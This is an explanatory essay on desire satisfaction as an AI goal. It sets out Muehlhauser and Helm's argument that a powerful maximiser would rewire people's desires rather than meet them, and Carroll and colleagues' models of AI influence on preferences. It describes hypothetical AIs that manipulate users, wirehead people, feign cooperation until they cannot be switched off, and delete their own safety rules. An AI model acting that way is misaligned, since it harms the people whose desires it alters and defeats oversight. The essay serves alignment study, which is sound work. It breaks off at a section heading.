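# Desire satisfaction as a goal for AI, and the risk that it would change people's desires instead of meeting them

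## What desire satisfaction means and why an AI might be given it as a goal

Desire satisfaction theory is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that what they desire comes about. It is one of the main positions in the philosophy of wellbeing, which studies what is ultimately good for someone, rather than things like money that are useful only for what they lead to. The theory also suggests a natural goal for a very capable artificial intelligence (AI), which is to find out what people want and bring it about. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) argued that a powerful machine with this goal would probably change what people want, because that is easier than supplying it. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. How widely its argument applies depends on what "satisfying a desire"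 means, and the phrase has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, and surveys such as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) cite Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* for the division. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, make a person's life better even if they neither enjoy nor want them. Desire theorists hold that wellbeing depends on whether the world matches what the person wants. If a woman learns Greek, all three may agree that her life is better for it but give different reasons. The hedonist would point to the pleasure it gave her, the objective list theorist to the knowledge itself, and the desire theorist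 to the fact that she wanted to know Greek.

*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the simplest version of the desire view, in which getting what we want is good in itself for us, not getting it is bad for us, and stronger desires count for more. Most desire theorists count only desires for things we want for their own sake. On this view, a skier who wants snow only for her holiday gains nothing from a snowfall if she has had to cancel the trip. To judge a whole life, a desire theorist can add up all its satisfactions and frustrations, or can ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. These methods can give different answers, since someone may prefer a life with fewer satisfied desires.

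Much of the theory's appeal is that it lets each person determine what is good for them. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Heathwood quotes, held that "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Unlike an objective list theorist, a desire theorist doesn't have to tell someone with no interest in friendship that he would be better off with friends. The desire theorist can still explain why friendship looks like a universal good, since nearly everyone wants it. The usual objection is that this gets the explanation backwards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* puts it, following Aristotle, we want to write a great novel because we think it would be a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy our desire.

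Desire theorists can also account for things people want besides pleasure. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank, so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. The customer picks the experiences in advance, perhaps two years' worth at a time, and once inside believes they are real. If only pleasure made a life good, plugging in for life would be an excellent choice. Nozick thought that we would refuse, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that other people did not build. A desire theorist can explain the refusal by saying that the person in the tank wanted to write a novel and has not written one.

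Nozick did not draw that conclusion. When he returned to the example in 1989, he wrote that a connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. Hedonists can also grant that the intuition is strong but attribute it to common-sense habits of mind that themselves help people get pleasure, since people who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it. So the thought experiment is weaker evidence for desire satisfaction theory in particular than for the broader claim that people care about more than how their lives feel.

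"Satisfaction" can mean two things. A desire is objectively satisfied if the desired thing happens, whether or not the person knows or feels it. It is subjectively satisfied if the person believes or feels that it has been met, even if it hasn't. Suppose a father wants his daughter, who is hiking abroad, to be safe. If she is lying in a ravine with a broken leg, but he has heard nothing and goes to bed content, his desire is satisfied subjectively but not objectively. If she is fine but he lies awake worrying, it is satisfied objectively but not subjectively.

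Standard versions of the theory use the objective sense, which has an odd consequence that Parfit pointed out. Someone meets a sick stranger, hopes that the stranger will recover, and never hears of them again. If the stranger recovers, the unrestricted theory implies that the well-wisher's life has gone better. Heathwood discusses a repair that counts only what enters or affects the person's experience, but it implies that a spouse's undiscovered affair does no harm. If an AI's goal is to maximize subjective satisfaction, a convincing lie to the father counts as much as a rescue. Muehlhauser and Helm specify the objective sense, so their argument does not depend on the machine deceiving anyone.

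### Desires, preferences, choices and reward signals

Discussions of this goal often use "desire" interchangeably with related terms such as "preference". A desire is an attitude towards some state of affairs. On the most common account, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A rival account ties desire to a disposition to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to have happened. A preference ranks one option above another.

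A choice is an act that depends on beliefs as well as desires. A diner who prefers soup to salad may order the salad because she wrongly thinks the soup has run out, and anyone who infers her preference from her order will get it backwards. A reward signal, by contrast, is a quantity inside a learning system, either a number in a program or a pattern of activity in a brain, that normally follows certain events and strengthens the behaviour that led to them.

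A reward signal is separate from the events it normally tracks, so a system can sometimes get the signal without the events. Wireheading means driving the signal directly, in a brain or a machine. Tomasik (2014) describes it as faking a reward signal, and observes that various kinds of organisms can do it. Rewiring, by contrast, means changing a person's brain so that they come to desire different things. A father with an electrode in his brain's reward system may still want his daughter to be safe, but after rewiring he may no longer care whether she is.

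### Giving the goal to a machine

Muehlhauser and Helm distrust the word "intelligence", which calls up modesty and good sense, and write instead of optimisation power: the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. A powerful optimiser with the goal of maximising paperclips would be very good at getting paperclips, and nothing in its power would make it honest along the way or content with the paperclips it had. The machine they have in mind has a utility function over states of the world, a rule that gives every possible world a number. It chooses the action *a* for which this sum is largest:

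Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*)

The sum runs over all possible worlds *w*. P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of *w* if the machine does *a*, and U(*w*) is the number the utility function assigns to *w*.

A machine whose utility function covers the outside world differs from one that maximises its own reward signal, which might do best by tampering with that signal (wireheading). A false reading would not raise the first machine's utility, which depends on the actual state of the world. Tomasik suggests that agents smart enough to see this would tend to leave their own signals alone, though he calls the argument speculative. However, human brains are part of the outside world, and nothing in the utility function rules out changing them.

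Someone has to write the utility function U. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a function that assigns each possible world utility in proportion to the happiness in it. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term. Defining it with other abstract words doesn't solve the problem, because the definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Justice or freedom would raise similar issues. Bostrom calls this the value loading problem: how to give an AI a chosen human value as its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, credited him with the term in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) and called the problem the most important issue about superintelligence.

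The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the difficulty overrated. He argues, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 20*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, that understanding ordinary ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, and that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need that understanding anyway. He seems largely right about understanding. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town whose characters run on a language model and have goals written in plain English. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, went round inviting every resident, though nobody had defined "party" in terms of memory registers. But Davis also found it hard to see what would then stop the machine from following the morality it understood, and Bostrom has an answer to that.

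The answer rests on what he calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves the goal as stated, but by a route its makers never considered and would have rejected. John Danaher goes through the examples in a commentary for the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology. Given the goal "make us smile", the machine paralyses people's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers rule out direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Given the goal "make us happy", it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains and leaves them running. This last case is also wireheading, done by a machine to people. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, mentions older examples of the pattern, including King Midas, wish-granting genies and the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*.

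Bostrom grants that so clever a machine might know that nobody meant this. But its final goal would still be to make us happy, and it would use its knowledge of what the programmers meant only as a means to that goal, for instance to appear cooperative until they could no longer switch it off. Danaher reports the objection, from Richard Loosemore among others, that this argument assumes one way of building AI, which developers don't have to use. The objection has some force when applied to hand-written utility functions, but less against the general worry, because a machine can understand a sentence and still pursue something other than what its author meant.

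Desire satisfaction seems to avoid the problem of a machine using electrodes to keep people in bliss. Hardly anyone wants to spend a lifetime that way, so a machine with the goal of giving people what they want would seem to have no reason to do it to them. The electrodes would also leave other desires unmet, since someone who wanted to write a novel would not have written it, and a parent who wanted their daughter rescued from a ravine would still have a daughter trapped there.

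Desire satisfaction also appeals to engineers for practical reasons. Pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to measure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the present dominance of desire theories to economists who faced that problem. They came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which people reveal through their choices, and this let them rank preferences, construct utility functions and use money as a standard of value. As late as 1920, A. C. Pigou located welfare in states of consciousness and used desires only as an indirect way to measure them, but later economists equated welfare with preference satisfaction. An engineer who needs a utility function for a machine can build on their work, which is already expressed in the mathematics that the machine uses to choose its actions.

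AI researchers have added ways to collect the data. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Both methods share the problem shown by the diner and her soup. Ratings have a further problem because people can only rate what seems good to them, so the father asleep in his bed would give the machine the highest rating.

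### Actual or idealised, moving or fixed

Even with perfect data, the designer has to decide which desires count toward the score. In one of Heathwood's examples, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He actually desires the pie, but his idealised desires, the ones he would have with full information and after reflection, probably don't include it. Many desire theorists prefer idealised desires for this reason, and Muehlhauser and Helm end by recommending theories based on them.

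The designer must also decide which desires count when people's desires change. A fixed target counts the desires people had at one set time, such as the day the machine was switched on. A moving target counts whatever people want at each moment, including after the machine has changed their desires. Suppose the machine's score is the total strength of the counted desires that are satisfied, and a woman wants, with strength 8, to live by the sea. The machine alters her brain so that she wants, just as strongly, to stay in the armchair where she is already sitting. It scores 8 with the moving target and nothing with the fixed one. The fixed target therefore doesn't reward the machine for altering her desire, but it also ignores changes she makes herself. If she had come to prefer the armchair on her own, the machine would still get its 8 points only by moving her to the coast.

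## The argument that changing desires costs less than meeting them

With a moving target, the machine scores 8 whether it makes the woman want to stay in her armchair or moves her to the coast, so the score gives it no reason to prefer either. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that once a machine has to satisfy many people with many desires, it does have a reason to change their desires instead of meeting them.

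### The premises

The argument is part of a longer exercise in which Muehlhauser and Helm go through several moral theories and ask what a very powerful machine would do with each as its goal. A machine that maximised pleasure could restructure people's brains so that lying immobile on the ground gave them the greatest possible pleasure. A machine that minimised suffering could kill everyone painlessly, since nobody would then be left to suffer. Their case against maximising desire satisfaction takes only a few sentences, and comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

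1. The dopaminergic reward system, a set of brain circuits that use the chemical messenger dopamine, implements human desire.
2. A powerful enough machine could alter that system and so change what people desire.
3. Each person's preferences are incoherent, so no possible world caters to all of them.
4. Different people's preferences conflict, so satisfying one person can mean thwarting another.
5. Therefore the machine could probably get more utility by rewiring people to be fully satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by building and maintaining a planet-wide utopia for their present preferences.

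In support of premise 3, Muehlhauser and Helm cite work on inconsistent choice by Maurice Allais in 1953 and by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981. People's choices can depend, for example, on the wording of the options. A man with incoherent preferences might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Whichever drink the machine gives him, he would rather have a different one. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that the machine does better to rewrite the source of such preferences, since no world could satisfy them.

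Premise 4 rests on zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If two tennis players want to win the same final, no amount of money or technology will let both win. If they wanted only to lie on the ground, both could do so. Lying on the ground is just an example, and Muehlhauser and Helm allow for any other desire that is free of conflict and easy to satisfy, given the peculiarities of human brains.

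The argument concerns objective satisfaction, so the rewired players count as successes. Each wants to lie on the ground and is doing so.

The passage ends with a warning from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity*, a 2010 analysis of what might follow if machines became more intelligent than people, he writes that we need to avoid an outcome in which an advanced AI "ensures that our values ...". The premises are meant to explain why a machine would have a reason to do this.

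### A worked example

Premises 3 and 4 concern incoherence and conflict, which limit the score a machine can reach by serving people's present desires, however many resources it uses. Cost enters with the conclusion, because the alternative to changing people's desires is to build and maintain a utopia for the whole planet. Some invented numbers illustrate how much each consideration contributes.

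Suppose 1,000 people have 20 desires each, or 20,000 in all. Of these, 15% conflict with other people's desires, so the machine cannot meet them, and each of the rest takes 5 units of resources to meet. Rewiring a person to have 20 desires that the machine can meet, and then meeting those desires, takes 30 units in total.

| Plan | Desires met | Total cost | Cost per desire met |
|---|---|---|---|
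| Serve present desires | 17,000 | 85,000 | 5 |
| Rewire everyone | 20,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 |

Rewiring people meets 3,000 more desires than the plan to meet their present ones, and uses 55,000 fewer units. It uses fewer units as long as it takes less than 85 per person, because meeting the present desires of all 1,000 people takes 85,000. If the machine had to meet those desires again every year but had to rewire people only once, the threshold would rise by 85 units per person each year. After ten years it would be 850, minus whatever it took to keep people alive on the ground.

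Even with unlimited resources, the machine can't make both tennis players win, so serving present desires scores at most 17,000, while rewiring scores 20,000. The machine therefore still has a reason to rewire. A moderate risk of failure doesn't remove that reason either. If rewiring works with probability *p*, and a failure leaves the person with no satisfied desires, its expected score is 20,000*p*, which is more than 17,000 whenever *p* is above 0.85.

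However, the machine could also meet the 17,000 desires within its reach and change only the 3,000 that conflict, an option Muehlhauser and Helm do not discuss. With unlimited resources, this also scores 20,000. Conflict alone therefore gives the machine a reason to make one of the tennis players lose interest in the trophy, but not to leave everyone lying on the ground.

The reason to choose the more drastic plan is that it uses fewer resources. A maximiser has reason to save resources only if it can use them to raise its score elsewhere, for instance by satisfying more people or guarding against accidents. If it can, then in the example it would alter every desire, since altering one takes 1.5 units and meeting one takes 5. The selective plan, which meets the 17,000 and alters the rest, would take 89,500 units, almost three times as much as altering them all. If altering a desire took 6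 units, the selective plan would use fewer resources, 103,000 units instead of 120,000, and the maximiser would choose it.

The example also holds the number of desires fixed, but a machine that can install desires could give each person 200 easy ones, raising the total to 200,000. Scoring by the share of desires satisfied would remove the incentive to add more, but rewiring would still score 100%, compared with 85% for meeting existing desires.

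### The argument as a decision process

The worked example treats rewiring as a single decision, but many AI systems deal with the same person repeatedly, and that person may change over time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by easing her worries about her health than by continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

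The model extends the Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of choices. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The machine looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over H steps (the horizon).

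An ordinary process has one reward function, which never changes. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has a whole family of them:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Each θ in the set Θ is a possible cognitive state of the person, which covers anything that affects how they would rate the machine's actions, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. R_θ is the reward function that goes with θ. The transition rule now has the form

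T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

so the machine's action aₜ at step *t* can change the person as well as the world. Writing R(…; θ) for R_θ, a machine with a moving target maximises the expected value of

U_RT = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

where the sum runs over all H steps. The person rates each step according to the cognitive state they are in at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and it is one of eight objectives that they compare.

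They illustrate it with a man called Bob, to whom an AI can show conspiracy material. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown it at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Showing him the material at each of *n* steps gives a total of −100 + 100(*n* − 1), while leaving him alone throughout gives 10*n*.

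| Steps | Show conspiracies every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob gives a higher score from the third step onward. His original objection lowers the score only once, because by the next step he no longer holds it. Similarly, if the 1,000 people in the worked example strongly desired not to be rewired, that desire would count against the plan only until the machine rewired them.

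We can't tell from the numbers which version of Bob the AI should listen to. In his natural state, he wants it never to show him conspiracies, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues give a mathematically identical example in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise, and she then wants to be nudged. Many people would object to the AI in Bob's case but not to the trainer.

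Bob's ratings are invented, so the result might depend on them. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, Theorem 1. It gives a condition for an influence incentive, meaning that every best policy for the AI's objective changes what the person wants, compared with the AI doing nothing. The theorem applies to finite processes without chance events in which the person has only two cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new. The person starts in θ_old, one particular action moves them to θ_new, and they can never go back.

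The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step from following policy π forever, starting in state s with a person in cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) × U_RT over the first h steps, as h → ∞

Let s₀ be the starting state, and s_new the state immediately after the action that changes the person. For a long enough horizon there is an influence incentive if some policy π satisfies

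r̄(π, s_new, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the person. In words, if the AI can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, then over a long enough period every best policy changes the person.

The proof uses a policy that changes the person as soon as possible and then follows π. Anything the AI loses up to that point is lost only once, so it affects the average less as the horizon grows, while the gain recurs at every step after the change. If the AI lost 1,000 points in total by changing someone and gained one extra point per step afterwards, it would have a higher total after 1,000 more steps.

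The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the AI stops. It doesn't cover the woman in the armchair either. If her new desire yields exactly the same reward per step as her old one, there is no long-run gain to outweigh even a small initial loss.

### What has to be true

The argument requires that people's desires depend on something a powerful machine can change, so it would not be much weaker if Premise 1 were false. The model doesn't include any claim about dopamine, and the AI in Bob's case changes him without touching his brain directly. If some other part of the brain turned out to implement desire, the machine would have a reason to alter that part.

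Premise 2 requires the machine to be able to replace existing desires with particular new ones that are easy to satisfy, and the change must last or be easy to renew. Most drugs and injuries that affect motivation are far less precise. Muehlhauser and Helm assume a machine with the skill to do this, and suggest that it might use nanotechnology, advanced pharmaceuticals or neurosurgery to maximise pleasure.

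The evidence for premise 3 is weaker than it looks. A man who orders tea or coffee depending on how the waiter phrases the question may be happy with either, so his inconsistent choices do not prove that no world would satisfy him. Muehlhauser and Helm later suggest that such choices may come from several valuation systems competing in the brain, one of which might have consistent preferences. But the argument does not need this premise. The worked example used only conflict between people, which is much harder to deny, and even a little conflict would lead a maximiser to change desires instead of meeting them. If conflict blocked only 1% of desires, serving people would score 19,800, while changing their desires would score 20,000.

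Adding up ratings over time relies on the contested assumption that a person's earlier and later ratings are on the same scale. Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows how badly this can go wrong. A person starts out rating inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers the AI to do nothing by the same margin both times. Yet real-time reward favours influence at every step but the last, only because the influenced person rates everything higher.

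This is a good reason not to treat the total as a measure of how well someone's life is going. But the argument is a prediction about a machine built to maximise the total, and such a machine will do so whether or not the total measures anything worthwhile.

The argument also assumes, though Muehlhauser and Helm do not say so explicitly, that the machine's goal is to satisfy whatever desires people have at the time. If the goal were to satisfy the desires people had at the start, changing those desires would do much worse than meeting them.

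The machine must also be what Muehlhauser and Helm call a superoptimizer. They illustrate this with a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that enforces whatever moral theory someone gives it. The name comes from the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows instructions so exactly that it polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie has unprecedented power to reshape the world, and it follows precise specifications literally, without the common sense that people would bring to them. A weaker machine might be unable to change anyone's desires, and a less literal one might treat "satisfy people's desires" as a request to leave those desires alone.

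The lack of an upper limit on the score also adds to the risk, but a limit would not remove it. A machine that stopped after satisfying 16,000 desires could reach its target by serving people as they are, using 80,000 units, or by rewiring 800 people, using 24,000. With a target this modest, it would not need to change anyone, but it would still have a reason to if it were also trying to save resources.

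One precaution is to give the machine a rule against altering people's brains. Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that such rules would work, because a rule separate from the machine's goal is an obstacle to that goal, and the machine could delete the rule or build another machine without it. This objection depends heavily on the machine's power, since a weaker one may be unable to do either.

They also object that a rule written into the goal needs exact definitions, even for weaker systems. Bob's brain changes when he becomes a conspiracy theorist, just as a student's brain changes when she learns Greek. Forbidding every such change would prevent the AI from teaching anyone anything, while forbidding only surgery and drugs would allow what it did to Bob.

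## Which desires should count, and from what time

A designer who cannot stop the machine from changing people's desires might still score it so that it gains nothing by doing so. This reply keeps desire satisfaction as the goal and attributes the bad result to which desires were counted. The machine in the worked example scored a point for every satisfied desire, including those it had created, and a desire theorist can deny that satisfying the created desires benefits the person.

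### Parfit's addictive drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tells the reader that he is about to make her life go better by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if she goes an hour without the drug, and he will give her ample supplies so that this never happens. The injections themselves are neither pleasant nor painful, and she will spend the rest of each day as she does now.

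She would presumably refuse, and regret the addiction afterwards. But on what Parfit calls a summative theory, which adds up fulfilled desires and subtracts unfulfilled ones, weighting each by its strength, he has made her better off. Suppose the morning craving has strength 9 and her wish to be free of the drug has strength 3. Even if we count that wish again every day, she gains 6 points a day, or 2,190 a year.

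Parfit shows that the obvious fix, ignoring any desire the person would prefer not to have, goes too far. Someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in pain, and would also much prefer not to have that desire. If that desire didn't count, her pain could not be bad for her on a desire-based view.

Parfit suggests counting only global preferences, meaning preferences about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. The reader prefers not to become an addict, and after the injection she would prefer to stop being one. Her morning cravings don't count, because she already took them into account when she formed the global preference. Parfit adds that summing has strange results even without drugs. A life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures a day, would score higher than fifty superb years if it went on long enough. David Velleman also objects to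 summing in *Well-Being and Time*. He argues that the value of a stretch of life depends on the order and structure of what happens in it, and not only on how the person is faring at each moment.

Counting global preferences would rule out the crude strategy of giving everyone a daily craving for something cheap. But Parfit's case is easy partly because the drug doesn't change the reader's opinion of addiction. A more skilful machine would change that too, so that she woke up glad to be an addict and thought her life was better for it. Her global preferences before and after the change would then conflict, and counting global preferences doesn't settle which of them to use.

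Parfit gives an everyday example of this kind of conflict. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he won't regret either choice. If only the preferences he ends up with counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He concludes that we must also count the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compare their strength. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading the play is the better evening for him.

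That is sensible advice for someone deciding how to spend an evening, who can't change how glad each option would make him. But a machine that can control how glad people are could make someone ecstatic about lying on the ground, and by Parfit's comparison that life would then be better than every alternative.

### Counting only frustration

Another repair is to give no credit for satisfying new desires. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested in 1980 that creating a preference is like entering a debit in a ledger, and that satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) defends what he calls antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal, while an unsatisfied preference makes things worse.

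This handles Parfit's drug example. A year of satisfied cravings adds nothing to the reader's life, and her wish to be free of the addiction goes unmet, so on balance Parfit has harmed her. This result doesn't depend on cravings being a defective kind of desire, because satisfying a new desire for poetry would add nothing either.

In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) argues that any desire theory needs a principle for combining satisfied and frustrated desires into an overall judgment of someone's wellbeing. The choice of principle matters a great deal. Suppose a person has 10 equally strong desires, 6 satisfied and 4 frustrated. The machine could satisfy the 4 frustrated desires, add 5 new ones that are easy to satisfy, replace the 4 with others that it then satisfies, or delete the 4. The table gives the gain in score from each option.

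| Way of counting | Meet the 4 | Add 5 easy ones | Replace the 4 | Delete the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires | +4 | +5 | +4 | 0 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | +8 | +5 | +8 | +4 |
| Fewest frustrated | +4 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Fixed target | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Antifrustrationism corresponds to minimizing the number of frustrated desires, which removes the reason to add new ones. But the machine gains as much by deleting the 4 frustrated desires as by meeting them, so it will do whichever is easier. The incentive to delete looks stronger than before, because a machine that counts satisfied desires gains nothing from deleting a desire unless it installs another in its place.

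An antifrustrationist can reply that this misapplies the doctrine. Fehige compares having a satisfied preference with not having the preference at all, but this person had the 4 desires, and they went unmet. If he wanted to see his brother again and the machine erased the wish in March, it is still true that he wanted it in February and that it never happened. This is a good reply, but it works only if a desire still counts after the person has lost it. Parfit's discussion of the desires of the dead gives some support for this. Suppose the lives of an exile's children go badly because of his mistakes as a parent, and he never hears of it. Parfit argues that if this is bad for him, it can hardly matter whether he was still alive when it happened.

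Antifrustrationism also has consequences that are hard to accept even when no machines are involved. If only frustrated preferences count, a thousand wonderful years with one hour of unwanted boredom would be slightly worse than no life at all. And if a person's desires stop counting when he dies, killing him removes the 4 frustrated desires as effectively as deleting them.

### Fixing the target

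Only the fixed target in the table favours meeting the person's desires over every way of changing them, because under that target a desire the machine erases still counts as unmet.

The designer still has to choose when to ask people what they want, and their answers vary from one day to the next. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, the average rate of changed answers ranged from about 6% to 20%, with more changes where the choice was harder. Some people seemed to have simplified their way of deciding over time, while others seemed to vary at random. These were judgements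 about strangers, and the figures may not apply to people's desires about their own lives. But a machine that took its target from a single session would have treated some temporary answers as permanent.

A larger problem is lock-in, where the machine keeps people's desires as they were when the designer set the goal, so that they cannot revise them. Carroll and colleagues study a fixed target as one of their eight objectives, and call it initial reward. In the notation of their model, the machine maximises

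U_IR = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start. That starting self rates every later step, however much the person has changed by then. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first asks him, the best policy is to show him conspiracies forever. Should he somehow recover, the AI will turn him back. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because a man whom the AI has kept in that state will say that he wants to stay in it.

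Lock-in can happen even to people who start out with ordinary views. Another of their examples is Charlie, who has unhealthy habits of thought and approves of them when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A chatbot that keeps maximising those preferences will encourage the habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a robot could go wrong with either kind of target. The human player carries onions to the pots and finished soups to the counter, and comes to enjoy whichever task they do more often. Suppose they initially care only about delivering soups. A robot with a fixed target has a reason to stop them from ever putting an onion in a pot, since they might come to like it. A robot with a moving target has a reason to block the plates until the player switches to carrying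 onions and comes to enjoy that instead, because each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, and so gives the player three chances for enjoyment rather than one.

A machine with a fixed target can still have a reason to change people. The zeros in the table show only that changing a desire adds nothing to the score by itself, and the change may still be a means to something on the list. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man they name Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to take up poetry, but once he is living as a poet he will hate it. A machine that scores by his original ambition therefore makes him a poet and keeps him at it, while he rates every step at −10.

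They offer a second example, which they admit is less plausible, in which the AI changes the desire on purpose. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. If the AI frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three, he will drink two. His rating by his original standard then rises from −1 to a perfect 0. But he is now anxious and still missing his target, so he rates the same situation at −5.

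### Whose rating to use

The fixed target and the moving target are two of several ways to decide which version of a person should do the rating. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on a handful of small examples. In one, a website that recommends things to read can show a user news or clickbait. The user rates clickbait higher at the time, but it leaves them disillusioned with the site, so later recommendations do worse. In the table below, Bob begins in his natural state and the user begins by trusting the site.

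| Objective | Who rates each step | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Shows conspiracies | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The person at the end | Shows conspiracies | Makes him a poet | News |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
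| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, but the AI must not alter how they would have developed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person at that step, with the AI looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person that the designer considers the right one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
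| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

The case for using the final rating is that people often judge better in hindsight. However, it gives the AI more freedom to manipulate people than real-time reward does, because their earlier objections never count. Converting Bob takes three steps to increase the AI's reward under real-time reward, but only one under final reward. In Derek's case, the AI pushes him into poetry until the last step and then stops, so that he admires poets again when he looks back on those unhappy years.

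Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in. If Charlie would have come to question his habits of thought without any chatbot, his later, wiser self does the rating from then on. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the ambitious Derek does the rating throughout, and the AI makes him a poet. Rating by the self a person would have been without the AI also limits what the AI can do for people, because it earns no credit for helping them outgrow desires they would otherwise have kept. If a student would never have cared about Greek on her own, her indifferent self would do the rating even after a tutor had taught her to love it.

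Making the AI shortsighted removes its reason to convert Bob, because the conversion loses 100 points now and brings a benefit only later. But clickbait brings its benefit immediately and loses trust later, so an AI that looks one step ahead serves clickbait every time it has a trusting user, while one that looks further ahead mostly doesn't. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

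It can also be hard to tell whether a system is shortsighted. A recommender that picks one video at a time may still choose the video it predicts will lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system on the results gives it the same policy as a system that planned the whole session from the start. Real recommenders don't match those conditions exactly, and nobody has established how close they come.

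Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI to influence how people develop at all, which prevents everything that happened to Bob and Derek. It also stops the AI trainer from getting a tired woman to exercise, since exercising would change what she wants.

The remaining option is privileged reward, where the designer picks one version of the person, such as who they would be after long reflection, and uses that version's preferences to evaluate everything. Carroll and colleagues do not object to this if the designer picks well, but picking is itself a moral judgement, and picking a version with admirable ambitions does not guarantee a good result. For example, if the designer picks the Derek who longs to be a poet, the AI will make him miserable.

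### Sharing the score between selves

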